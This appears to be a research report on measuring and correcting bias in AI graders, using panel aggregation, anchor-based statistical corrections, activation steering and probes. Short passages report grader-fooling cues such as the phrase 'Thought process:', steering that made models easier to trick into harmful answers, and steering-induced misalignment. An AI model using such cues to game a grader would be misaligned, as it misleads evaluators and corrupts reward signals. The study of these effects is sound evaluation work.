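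The mathematical guarantee for CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, assumes that the factors are independent and affect the graders in unrelated (orthogonal) patterns. For example, if all the graders reflected quality equally, some would have to reward length and others penalise it by the same total amount. The assumption therefore fits poorly when every grader favours long answers. Zhao and colleagues offer an adjustment for such cases. In their simulations, it improved results when the assumption was false and made them slightly worse when it was true.

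The other version, CARE-Tensor, suits verdicts and preferences. It sorts items into four hidden types, based on whether an item is good or bad and whether it has some distorting feature. It needs three groups of graders whose scores are independent once the type is known, much as the Dawid-Skene model needs three independent graders.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six scoring tasks, CARE-SVD's average error was 5% to 33% lower than a plain average's. The paper's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction relative to majority vote on one dataset, where the reduction relative to the plain average was 9%.

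CARE-Tensor was more accurate than the plain average on all six tasks with verdicts or preferences. The largest gain was on pairs of summaries, where accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. CARE-SVD was less accurate than the plain average on three of these tasks, with 54% against 63% on one of them, but it beat CARE-Tensor on two others. An analyst would need some labelled items to know which version to trust.

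CARE also reduced the effect of some tricks meant to fool the graders. When wrong answers contained the phrase "Thought process:", majority vote accepted 67% of them and CARE-Tensor accepted none. When they contained the word "Solution", majority vote accepted 56% and CARE-Tensor accepted 37%.

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining votes, but did not test CARE. CARE's gains on small models suggest that some shared errors can be removed. It is less clear how much CARE would help with leading models, whose errors are more alike.

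### Choosing the graders

The safest way to choose a panel is to run more candidate graders than needed on an anchor set and compare their errors. After removing each grader's offset, the analyst can calculate the panel's error with and without each candidate.

A weaker grader can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes from the other graders. Suppose the average of three graders has a typical error of 12 marks, and a fourth grader's typical error is 17. Adding the fourth grader lowers the panel's typical error to 11.4 if its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the panel's, but raises it to 12.7 if the correlation is 0.8.

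In Kohli's data, the estimated number of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so a few dozen anchors are too few to compare correlations reliably. When many panels are compared on the same anchors, the best one will also look better on those anchors than on new essays. The final check should therefore use anchors that were not used to choose the panel.

The same anchors can show whether an elaborate voting rule is worth using. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* trained a program to use a small labelled sample to choose between majority vote and three alternatives. The program chose majority vote for all eight new collections of factual claims.

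### An example budget

Suppose a school has $1,200 to mark 2,000 essays, each out of 100. An AI call costs 1 cent and a human mark costs $4. After the school removes the offsets, each AI grader's error has a variance of 200. Of this, 100 comes from errors that all the graders share, 60 from the grader's own consistent disagreement about particular essays, and 40 from random variation between calls. These figures are invented to show how the choices compare.

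With *k* graders called *m* times each, the error variance on one essay is 100 + 60/*k* + 40/(*km*). Dividing this by the number of randomly chosen anchors gives the approximate variance of the corrected class average. After paying for the AI calls, the school spends the rest of its budget on anchors.

| Plan | Cost of AI calls | Anchors | 95% margin for the average | Typical error on one essay |
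|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one call | $20 | 295 | ±1.6 | 14.2 |
| Five graders, one call each | $100 | 275 | ±1.3 | 11.0 |
| Ten graders, one call each | $200 | 250 | ±1.3 | 10.5 |
| Five graders, ten calls each | $1,000 | 50 | ±2.9 | 10.7 |

Going from one grader to five is clearly worthwhile, since it requires only 20 more anchors and reduces both the typical error on an essay and the margin for the class average. Calling each of the five graders ten times instead of once requires another 225 anchors. This reduces the typical error on an essay by only about 0.2 marks and more than doubles the margin for the class average. Ten graders look slightly better than five, but only if the school can find five more that are just as accurate and no more similar to the rest.

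None of these plans can bring the typical error on one essay below 10, the square root of the shared variance, no matter how many extra calls are made. Anchors might make a lower error possible. If they showed that half of the shared variance came from the graders rewarding length more than people do, correcting for length would reduce the five-grader panel's typical error from 11.0 to 8.4.

The school should also use some of its human marking to check the markers. With four markers, it could have all of them mark the same 20 essays, chosen to cover the full range of quality, and divide another 195 randomly chosen essays among them, for the same total of 275 markings. If only the 195 random essays count towards the correction, the margin for the average rises from 1.3 to about 1.5 marks. But the school can use the 20 shared essays to find out whether one marker is much more lenient than the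 others before that leniency affects the correction.

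## How do activation-level methods work on a biased grader, and what else do they change?

Activation-level methods work inside the model as it grades. Steering and erasure change the activations, so the model produces a different score. A probe only reads the activations, and an analyst can use its output to correct the finished scores more accurately.

### Building a steering vector

An engineer who wants to steer a grader usually takes four steps:

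1. Collect biased and unbiased judgments. The best material is pairs that differ only in the suspected cause of the bias, such as the same answer with and without a note praising it.
2. Record the activations at one layer for every judgment, then subtract the unbiased average from the biased average. The result is the steering vector.
3. While the model grades new work, subtract a multiple of this vector from the activations at that layer. The later layers then run as usual. Adding the vector instead should make the bias worse.
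4. Try several layers and strengths on labelled examples, keep the best combination, and test it on other labelled examples.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every piece of text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number rises with an answer's quality and the second rises when a note praises the answer. Two answers have activations of (5, 1) and (7, 3) without the note, and (5, 3) and (7, 5) with it. The note changes the activations by an average of (0, 2), and subtracting this from the activations with the note restores the originals.

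Now suppose the engineer compares different answers, and the ones with a note also happen to be better. The average difference might then be (1, 2). Subtracting it would remove the note's effect but also lower the model's estimate of every answer's quality.

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of choosing a layer and strength, although its aim was to reduce social stereotypes in a model's answers to questions. The researchers built vectors for Mistral 7B from 300 pairs of prompts for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age and race. Biased and unbiased prompts became easy to tell apart at layers 13 and 14, where steering also started to work well. They tried strengths from −2 to 2. A strength of 1.6 improved accuracy on the bias questions the most, by 13.6%, but lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by 3.8%.

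### Optimized vectors and erasure

Instead of averaging activations, an engineer can search for a vector that produces the desired verdicts. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vector to reduce

−log *P*(desired verdict) − log(1 − *P*(undesired verdict))

If the desired verdict has a probability of 0.2 and the undesired one 0.8, this loss is 3.2. It falls to 0.2 if the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. An optimized vector can work with few examples, but training rewards any change that produces the desired verdict, including one unrelated to the bias.

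Erasure removes a direction from the activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a vector of length one, the new activations are

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The amount removed depends on how strongly each piece of work activates that direction, whereas steering subtracts the same amount from everything.

Suppose a model's activations include an estimate of quality and a number that represents length, and its score is the quality estimate plus half the length number. A long essay with quality 10 and length 4 scores 12, while an equally good short essay with length 0 scores 10. Steering that subtracts 2 from the length number lowers both scores by 1, to 11 and 9. The average is now right, but the long essay still has a 2-point advantage. Erasing the length number gives both essays a 10.

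In this simple model, steering has the same effect as subtracting an offset from the finished scores. Real models have further layers that do more than add numbers, so steering can change some essays' scores more than others, and not necessarily the scores that need correcting. If the directions for length and quality overlap, erasing the length direction also removes some information about quality.

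*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests LEACE, a 2023 method, as an alternative to steering for graders but does not test it. The paper describes LEACE as making the smallest change to activations needed to stop any linear probe from recovering a feature.

### Steering against self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a grader from favouring its own work. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the summary it judged better for each article. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order changed its choice. Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on which summary was really better, although a panel of models can share errors. People then checked 283 of the panel's decisions.

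The researchers called Llama's choice of its own summary unjustified if the panel preferred GPT-3.5's, and justified if the panel agreed with Llama. In a third group of cases, Llama and the panel both preferred GPT-3.5's summary. They built two types of vector, averaged and optimized, each with two prompts: one that told Llama which summary was its own and one that hid this. Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the unjustified self-preferences.

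The paper's main results table is hard to interpret because its caption conflicts with the text. The caption defines every figure as a flip rate, the share of decisions that changed. By that definition, a prompt warning Llama about self-preference changed all of its justified choices and none of its unjustified ones, which is implausible. The text defines stability as the share of correct decisions that stayed the same. If the prompt's figures follow that definition, it preserved 100% of the justified self-preferences and 88% of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary, so it had little effect. The figures for the optimized vector with authorship shown are ambiguous in the same way, and the appendix doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

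The remaining rows can be read as flip rates. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical set of 100 decisions: 20 unjustified self-preferences, 40 justified ones and 40 correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. The panel's votes are treated as correct.

| Method | Unjustified self-preferences flipped | Justified self-preferences flipped | Correct choices of GPT-3.5 flipped | Overall accuracy |
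|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82% |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 55% |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 54% |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61% |

Steering would make this grader much less accurate. With authorship hidden, the averaged vector would improve accuracy only if more than 36% of all decisions were unjustified self-preferences, assuming the other two kinds of decision were equally common. Fine-tuning did better, but the researchers appear to have trained on all the examples, so its figures may be too favourable.

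Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or a pattern that no single direction can capture. A simpler possibility is that the averaged vectors mainly represented "choose the other summary", since they flipped most choices of Llama's own summary, whether right or wrong. Steering brought Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary close to the panel's rate, but like an offset correction, it could fix the average while getting many individual decisions wrong.

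The labels are also least reliable for the supposedly unjustified self-preferences, where they matter most. People agreed with the panel on 80% of the decisions they checked, but on only 44% of these. Since there were only two summaries to choose from, they presumably agreed with Llama on the other 56%. If the vector reversed Llama's choice in 97% of these cases, regardless of which choice was right, Llama's agreement with people would fall from 56% to 44%.

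Some apparent self-preference may just be guessing on difficult pairs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the graders' uncertainty. In half of the experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant after accounting for that uncertainty. A vector built from pairs where the grader was guessing may have little to do with self-preference.

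### Steering against misleading cues

Xu, Li and colleagues used cleaner pairs, each containing essentially the same answer. They took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue that should not affect the score. Some cues were notes, such as one saying that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful or that an extremist had written it. Others changed the answer's length, tone or citations. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For six of the seven kinds, people compared samples with and without the cue and rated them about equally good.

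Seven models graded the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered every grader's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues usually had little effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, the only one that clearly raised scores was a note claiming careful revision, which added about 0.8 points.

The researchers examined the activations of three open-weight models, but all their steering results come from Llama 3.1 8B. They built the steering vectors from cases where a cue had changed the score by at least two points. They also limited the steering strength so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and steering disturbed the ranking of the answers no more than adding the cue to the text did.

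To test whether the vectors controlled the bias, the researchers added them to the activations for answers without any cue. They repeated this with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from other cues. The table shows how far the scores moved, measured as the average number of points by which scores must shift to turn the old distribution into the new one.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own vector | Other cues' vectors | Random vectors |
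|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Poor reviews from others | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| No human review | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random vectors had little effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change in scores. Vectors from other cues had roughly 40% to 45% of the effect of the matching vector. The cues therefore seem to share a component, which might include general severity, but each also has its own.

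Subtracting the vectors partly undid the bias. On examples not used to build the vectors, it reduced the difference between the score distributions with and without a cue by 45% to 54% for the three cues tested. Having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue reduced the difference by only 9% to 15%.

All three cues had lowered scores, so the experiment does not show that steering can correct leniency. Xu, Li and colleagues also steered only on answers whose scores they knew had fallen by at least two points. In normal use nobody would know which scores had fallen, and subtracting the vector when grading every answer would probably make the scores of unaffected answers too high. The researchers present their steering as a test of what causes the bias and "not a proposed debiasing method".

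### Steering general leniency

No published study appears to have steered a grader's general leniency and then checked the new scores against human marks. The closest is *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026), which tested 25 open-weight models with up to about 10 billion parameters. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

The researchers used responses from an English writing test for college students in Taiwan. For each criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary, a language model rewrote good responses to make them worse on that criterion alone. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the originals and the worse versions.

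Five of the six vectors raised scores, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6. But they did not act on separate criteria. If a response had bad grammar, for example, the vocabulary vector raised its score about as much as the grammar vector did. Across all the criteria, the matching vector's advantage was only 0.007 points. After the researchers removed the component shared by all the vectors, what remained no longer raised scores.

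The shared component works like a general leniency control, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether using it brings scores closer to human marks. The models were poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and human scores. The vector for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, which suggests that the models' scores may depend heavily on surface features.

Researchers could test this directly by grading the same essays under a lenient prompt and a strict one, then building a vector from the difference in activations. They would choose the vector's strength on some human-marked essays and measure the grader's errors on others. They should also compare the results with a constant score offset estimated from the essays used to choose the strength, because adding the same vector every time may do little more than shift all the scores by a similar amount.

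A leniency vector might also stop working when the output format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced how five open-weight models graded work. Whether the answer was a rating or a category, the models used many of the same components to judge the work, then used different components to produce each kind of answer. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Steering a single component raised the rating to 4. A vector that acts mainly on the components that produce ratings may affect pass-or-fail verdicts differently, so it needs a separate test for each format.

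### Side effects of steering

Too much steering can ruin a model's output. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example in which researchers steered Gemma 2 9B to be more willing to accept changes to itself. The model answered fluently at a steering strength of 2, but at 10 it kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" An AI grader still counted the repetitive answer as showing the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to measure fluency separately.

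Damage to a grader can be harder to see. In the experiments by Xu, Li and colleagues, the model usually still gave valid whole-number scores under strong steering, but it ranked the answers differently. Adding the vector for poor reviews reduced the rank correlation with the original scores to 0.58, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.95. Even with the best correction for that cue, the rank correlation with the scores given before the cue was added was only 0.67. An engineer who checks only that the scores are valid, or that their average is right, could miss the change in ranking.

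Steering can also affect abilities unrelated to the bias. Siddique and colleagues tested four methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on general exam questions and found that steering reduced performance the least. Steering improved results by an average of 12.8% on new questions from the dataset used to build the vectors, but by only 8.3% on a second bias test and 1% on a third.

Switching off whole components is a more drastic intervention, and its side effects vary by model, so findings from one model may not apply to another. When Feldhus and colleagues switched off the components that Gemma 3 12B uses for grading in both formats, its accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%. Switching off an equal number of random components left it at 56%. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off random components did more harm, leaving accuracy at 20%, compared with 48% after switching off the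 grading components.

Some evidence suggests that steering also carries safety risks. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built vectors from models that had learned to write insecure code from other researchers' examples. Adding these vectors to an ordinary model made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is weak evidence about graders, because a vector for reducing leniency would come from very different data. Cao and colleagues also describe two more relevant kinds of vector from earlier work, one meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests and the other to enforce an output format. Both made it easier to trick models into answering harmful requests. A steered grader that also writes feedback for students, or that judges whether other models' answers are safe, should have its own safety tests.

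### Probes that estimate confidence

A probe avoids these side effects because it does not change the activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to estimate the probability that a grader's verdict is correct. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, taken from the last piece of text. Training chooses the weights that minimise the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the verdict is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong.

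The researchers compared the probes with two common measures of confidence: the confidence the grader states in words, and how often it gives the same verdict in ten attempts. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained the probe on examples from the two PPE collections and tested it on separate examples.

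| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten attempts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, answers that can be checked | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The probe did much better on three of the four sets and needed about a tenth of the computation of ten attempts. On RewardBench, which is easier than the others, the probe predicted more mistakes than the grader made. For a smaller, fine-tuned Llama grader, the gap on RewardBench was 19 points for the probe and less than 1 point for stated confidence. A probe therefore needs checking on the kind of work it will be used for, even if it did well on another set.

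In these experiments, the prompt asked the grader to express its uncertainty before giving a verdict so that the probe could use that uncertainty. This request might affect the verdict, even though the probe itself can't.

### Probes that detect bias or read quality

Xu, Li and colleagues used a probe to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower Llama 3.1 8B's score for an answer by at least one point. The probe measured how far the activations at each layer lay along the bias directions. On three benchmarks that were not in its training data, the probe had an AUC of 0.82, which means that it would correctly rank a random pair of answers, one whose score fell and one whose score did not, 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only the text of the answers, had an AUC of 0.62 on the same benchmarks.

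A more complex predictor scored 0.90 on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.87 for the simple probe, but fell to 0.75 on the new ones. Holding out other benchmarks gave the simple probe scores between 0.80 and 0.83, so its result did not depend on that choice. However, the new benchmarks contained the same kinds of cue as the training data, so the test doesn't show that the probe would recognise a new kind of bias.

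An engineer could use such a probe to decide when to steer. Xu, Li and colleagues describe CAST, a 2025 method that steers a model only when its activations match a chosen pattern. They suggest a similar approach for graders, which might reduce the damage to work that needs no correction, but they have not tried it.

Probes can also estimate quality directly. Huang and colleagues trained them to predict human scores from the activations of their 25 base models. At the best layer, the probes explained an average of 77% of the variance in human scores for the longest writing task, 63% for the medium one and 43% for the shortest. The models' own scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, which corresponds to about 17% of the variance.

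The models therefore seem to contain more information about an essay's quality than their scores reflect. But the comparison favours the probes. Each task had only 21 to 30 responses, the researchers reported the result from the best of 16 to 42 layers, and the correlation of 0.41 is for all three tasks combined. After the researchers allowed for the choice of layer, the probes clearly beat chance on the shortest task in only nine models.

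The information about quality usually weakened near the end of the network, and the last layer typically retained about two-thirds of what the best layer had. LAGER, a method by Lai and colleagues (2025), uses the earlier layers. As Xu, Li and colleagues explain, it calculates how strongly each layer favours each possible score, combines the layers, and takes a probability-weighted average. If the combined probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, the score is 4.4. These scores agree better with human ratings, without any change to the grader itself.

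### Using a probe in a statistical correction

The simplest way to use a probe is to add its reading to the regression that corrects individual scores:

human mark = *a* + *b* × AI mark + *c* × probe reading

The analyst estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the anchor set. The grader at the start of this report gave long essays 4 extra marks. If a probe reads 1 for the long essays and 0 for the others, the regression gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = −4. The adjusted scores then match all five human marks, which puts the essays back in the right order.

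Length can be measured by counting words, so it doesn't require a probe. A probe is more useful when the cause of the bias is hard to measure from the text, such as how strongly the grader responds to a confident tone. Human marks are still essential because they show whether people also reward that tone.

The regression should not use a probe's readings on the same anchors the probe was trained on. With 4,096 activations and 100 anchors, a probe can easily fit the human marks perfectly by chance, and the regression would then give its readings far too much weight. One solution is to split the anchors into five groups and produce the readings for each group with a probe trained on the other four. The readings add only one coefficient to the regression, however many activations the probes use.

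A probe can also make a corrected average more precise. In PPI++, the analyst can replace the AI's scores with predictions from the regression above. If the anchors are a random sample and each prediction comes from a model trained on other items, a bad probe will add little precision but will not bias the average in large samples.

The benefit depends on how closely the predictions follow the human marks. In the earlier PPI++ example, a squared correlation of 0.375 made 200 anchors as informative as 320 human labels. If a probe raised it to 0.5, the same anchors would be as informative as 400. A probe might save more labels than Dorner and colleagues' limit allows, because it can help model how the grader's errors depend on the question, a case their proof excludes.

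Using a probe's confidence without new human marks is riskier. The earlier grader passed 800 of 1,000 items when 727 were actually good. About 86.4% of its passes and 82% of its fails were correct. A perfectly calibrated probe's average confidence would match these rates, and the analyst could estimate the number of good items as 800 × 0.864 + 200 × 0.18, or 727. If the probe's confidence were 6.7 points too low on every verdict, the average gap for the large Llama model on RewardBench, the estimate would fall to 687, making the estimated pass rate 4 points too low. The analyst could detect and correct this error by having humans mark a random sample of the new batch.

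The probe can also help choose those items. People could mark half of the items where the probe is uncertain and one in 20 of the rest, so that more of their time goes to likely mistakes. The analyst must then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

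## When does correcting scores beat changing the grader?

No published study appears to have both corrected a grader's scores and steered its activations using the same human marks. Barzdukas and colleagues compared steering only with a warning in the prompt and with fine-tuning. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* tested several rival corrections but no steered grader.

The closest comparison is in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where showing a grader human-rated examples in its prompt worked better than fitting a line to its scores. But the paper measured success by correlation with human scores. Within a single rubric, a fitted line can't raise that correlation, but it can lower it by sloping the wrong way. If the true correlation is 0.13, about the level of the fine-tuned graders in that study, a line fitted to 40 anchors slopes the wrong way about one time in five.

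Whether to correct the scores or change the grader therefore depends on how each method can affect each kind of error, and on tests that examined one method at a time.

### Why rescaling cannot reorder essays

Suppose a teacher thinks essay A is better than essay B, but an AI grader gives A 12 marks and B 14. An increasing map from raw to corrected scores can't fix this, because it never gives 12 a higher corrected value than 14. This applies to an offset, a line with a positive slope, percentile matching and isotonic regression, however many anchors the analyst has.

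*Quantiles, Not Points* shows the same thing in data from four graders and five collections of rated text. Of 17 corrections, 14 significantly reduced the error in the scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. Even the corrections that could have reordered items didn't improve the ranking.

Rescaling can also make a ranking worse, for example by merging two scores into one. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a correction turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on one set of summaries, and the model's rank agreement with humans (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.62 to 0.54. On another dataset, agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.58.

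Because of this limit, a school that plans to correct its grader's scores should pick the grader that ranks essays best, even if it is very strict. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 180 points. The best linear correction leaves a typical error of 144 points for a grader whose scores correlate with those marks at 0.6, and 156 points for one at 0.5, however strict or lenient each grader is on average. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing ways to measure the confidence of language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Once labels were available, rescaling made nearly every measure well calibrated, so the important difference was how well each one ranked right answers above wrong ones.

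### Offsets and smooth compression

For an offset, correcting the scores is clearly better. About 30 anchors gave nearly all the possible improvement on the Brazilian essays. Steering also requires human marks, because an engineer needs them to choose the vector's strength, and the same marks are enough to estimate the offset directly. If the vector moves some scores more than others, it may also change the ranking, and someone has to check whether the new ranking is better.

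A straight line fitted to about 100 anchors can correct smooth compression. Changing the grader may achieve little more, judging by fine-tuning experiments on three open-weight models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* trained them to grade health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The spread of their scores grew from 32% of the human spread to 108%, which a line could have done without any training. Their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

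The researchers also split the change in each grader's scores into parts. At most 3.5% of the change, measured in squared units, moved the scores towards the human ones. Some of the rest widened the gaps in the grader's existing ranking, but most of it reshuffled the scores in ways unrelated to that ranking or to the human scores. These results concern fine-tuning, and steering might behave differently, but they show why a wider spread of scores is poor evidence of better judgement.

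### Errors linked to features of the work

A regression that includes essay length can change how essays rank, because it corrects long and short essays differently. It works if length has roughly the effect built into the formula and the anchors include good and bad essays of different lengths. It then uses fewer resources than steering and is easier to check.

The analyst doesn't always have to name the feature. CallM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, uses the embeddings of the answers to find the grader's errors. The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group of items. Part of that limit is the product of how much of the grader's error the embeddings miss and how much of the group's membership they miss, so this part is zero if the embeddings fully capture either one. For example, the embeddings might not show which answers came from the grader's own model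 family, but they might capture the polished style that the grader overrates. CallM could then correct the favouritism without identifying the family.

If the embeddings capture neither the error nor the group, the bias can remain even when the corrected scores look perfectly calibrated overall. Giving CallM the name of the group removes this problem, but the analyst must first suspect that the bias involves that group.

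When the available features don't explain an error, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. People can mark the essays, a probe can read the grader's activations, or an engineer can change how the grader works. Xu, Li and colleagues built a probe that predicted harmful score changes better than a model given only the text, so activations can contain useful information that is hard to get from the essay.

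Steering still requires someone to suspect a cause, because the engineer needs examples with and without it. But it has an advantage when the cause is much easier to add to a text than to measure. For instance, an engineer can have a language model rewrite 200 answers in a more confident tone without being able to measure well how confident a new answer sounds. If the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, the engineer can build the vector without human marks. Xu, Li and colleagues needed only about 100 runs of the model to tune the strength of each vector. But people still have to check that the rewritten answers are as good as the originals, and that the steered scores are closer to human ones.

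### Scores with almost no information

When Youden's J is zero, no adjustment of the grader's verdicts can separate good work from bad. For scores on a scale, Morandi suggests that no correction will make a grader usable if its fitted slope is below about 0.3.

The correlation is a safer guide than the slope, because the slope also depends on how spread out the human and AI marks are. A grader with a correlation of 0.9 whose marks are four times as spread out as the human ones has a slope of only 0.225, but a linear correction works very well on it. A grader with a correlation of 0.2 whose marks are half as spread out as the human ones has a slope of 0.4, which is above Morandi's threshold, even though its scores explain only 4% of the variance in human marks.

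The probabilities behind such a grader's scores are worth checking before the grader is replaced. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the models almost always gave a high number when they wrote down their confidence. The researchers then read the probabilities of five labels instead. "Very high" was still the most likely label for almost every answer, but the five probabilities together gave a useful signal in all four models tested.

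A probe may also find information about quality that the scores don't reflect, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues on English writing tests. Otherwise the school needs a different grader or more human marking. Steering is a poor choice here unless there is evidence that one bias is hiding a good judgement.

### Access, labels and side effects

| | Correcting scores | Steering activations |
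|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The finished scores | The model's internals |
| Human marks needed | About 30 for an offset, 100 for a line, and often hundreds for many features | Enough to choose the layer and strength, plus a separate test set |
| Other data needed | Any features in the formula | Pairs of texts with and without the cause |
| Effect on written feedback | None | Possible, and hard to predict |
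| Record needed to explain a mark | Raw score, features and formula | Exact model, prompt, vector, layer and strength |
| After a change of model | Score the anchors again and refit | Rebuild the vector, choose its settings again and retest |

Access to the model often determines which method a school can use, because steering normally requires an open-weight model, and some of those are too large for most schools to run. Kimi K3, one of the graders in *Quantiles, Not Points*, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A school that wants to steer may therefore have to use a weaker grader, and steering would have to make up for that weakness before it could beat correcting the stronger grader's scores.

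Correcting scores changes the mark but not the comments. A lenient grader might call an essay excellent and give it 16 out of 20. If the correction lowers the mark to 13, the student gets praise that doesn't match it. Steering could in principle change the mark and comments together. An easier solution is to generate the comments after the correction, with the final mark included in the prompt.

A corrected mark is easier to defend in an appeal than a mark from a steered grader. The school can show the raw mark and the amount it subtracted, and if it later finds a mistake in the formula, it can recompute every mark in seconds. With a steered grader, the school has to grade the essay again without steering to show what the mark would have been.

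A transparent formula can also make people uncomfortable. To offset a grader's bias against non-native phrasing, for example, a school would have to measure that phrasing and use a regression that adds marks for it. The school may not want to collect that information, and other students may object to the extra marks. With a steered grader, the school would not have to record each student's phrasing, but it would still have to test whether the bias had gone.

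Both repairs can fail after a small change to the prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order of rubric levels, the score labels or the reference answer shifted the scores. Commercial graders can also change without notice, as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* warns. A school that runs a saved copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem, whether or not it steers the model.

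### A changed grader needs its own correction

Steering a grader changes its error rates, so a correction fitted before steering no longer applies. Suppose the grader from the earlier Rogan-Gladen example marks a large batch in which 72.7% of the essays are good. Steering changes its sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.85 and its specificity from 0.60 to 0.80, so it now passes 67.3% of the batch. The old correction would give

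(0.673 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.496

which is 23 points too low. With the new error rates, the result is correct:

(0.673 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.727

Fiedler found the same kind of failure when one correction was used for two models whose answers the grader judged differently. Morandi lists changes in the grader or the human raters as the main way corrections fail in practice.

The school doesn't need new human marks to correct the steered grader's scores. The steered grader can rescore the old anchor essays, and the analyst can fit a new correction to the results. But the steered grader would look better than it is on the anchors that the engineer used to choose the layer and strength, so the analyst needs different anchors to fit the correction. With 200 human-marked essays, the engineer might use 100 to choose the settings and leave the other 100 for the analyst.

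The two repairs can therefore work together. Steering might reduce an error that depends on the essay, and the statistical correction would then remove any remaining offset.

For estimating an average, steering may not be worth the extra step. In the example above, it raises J from 0.55 to 0.65, but with PPI++ and unlimited AI marking, 200 random anchors would be worth about 323 human labels instead of 320. The steered grader catches more bad essays but wrongly fails more good ones, and most of the essays are good.

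### Graders as a source of rewards

AI developers also use graders to train other models. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

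Subtracting the average score cancels any error that is the same for every answer. Suppose four answers deserve 5, 7, 9 and 11 marks, and the grader gives each one 3 marks too many. The differences from the average are still −3, −1, 1 and 3. But if the grader gives 4 extra marks to the worst answer alone, because it is long, the scores are 9, 7, 9 and 11, and the differences are 0, −2, 0 and 2. Training then stops discouraging the worst answer and penalises the answer that deserves 7 more heavily.

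GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any uniform stretching. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a linear correction with a positive slope therefore has no effect on training. For pass-or-fail rewards, this includes every correction that depends only on the verdict and scores a pass above a fail, because a linear function can map two values to any other two.

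If the grader's errors are random, the result depends on J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the share of wrong answers, *p*, as changing at the rate

−*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. At zero, there is no systematic change. The researchers saw the same boundary when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

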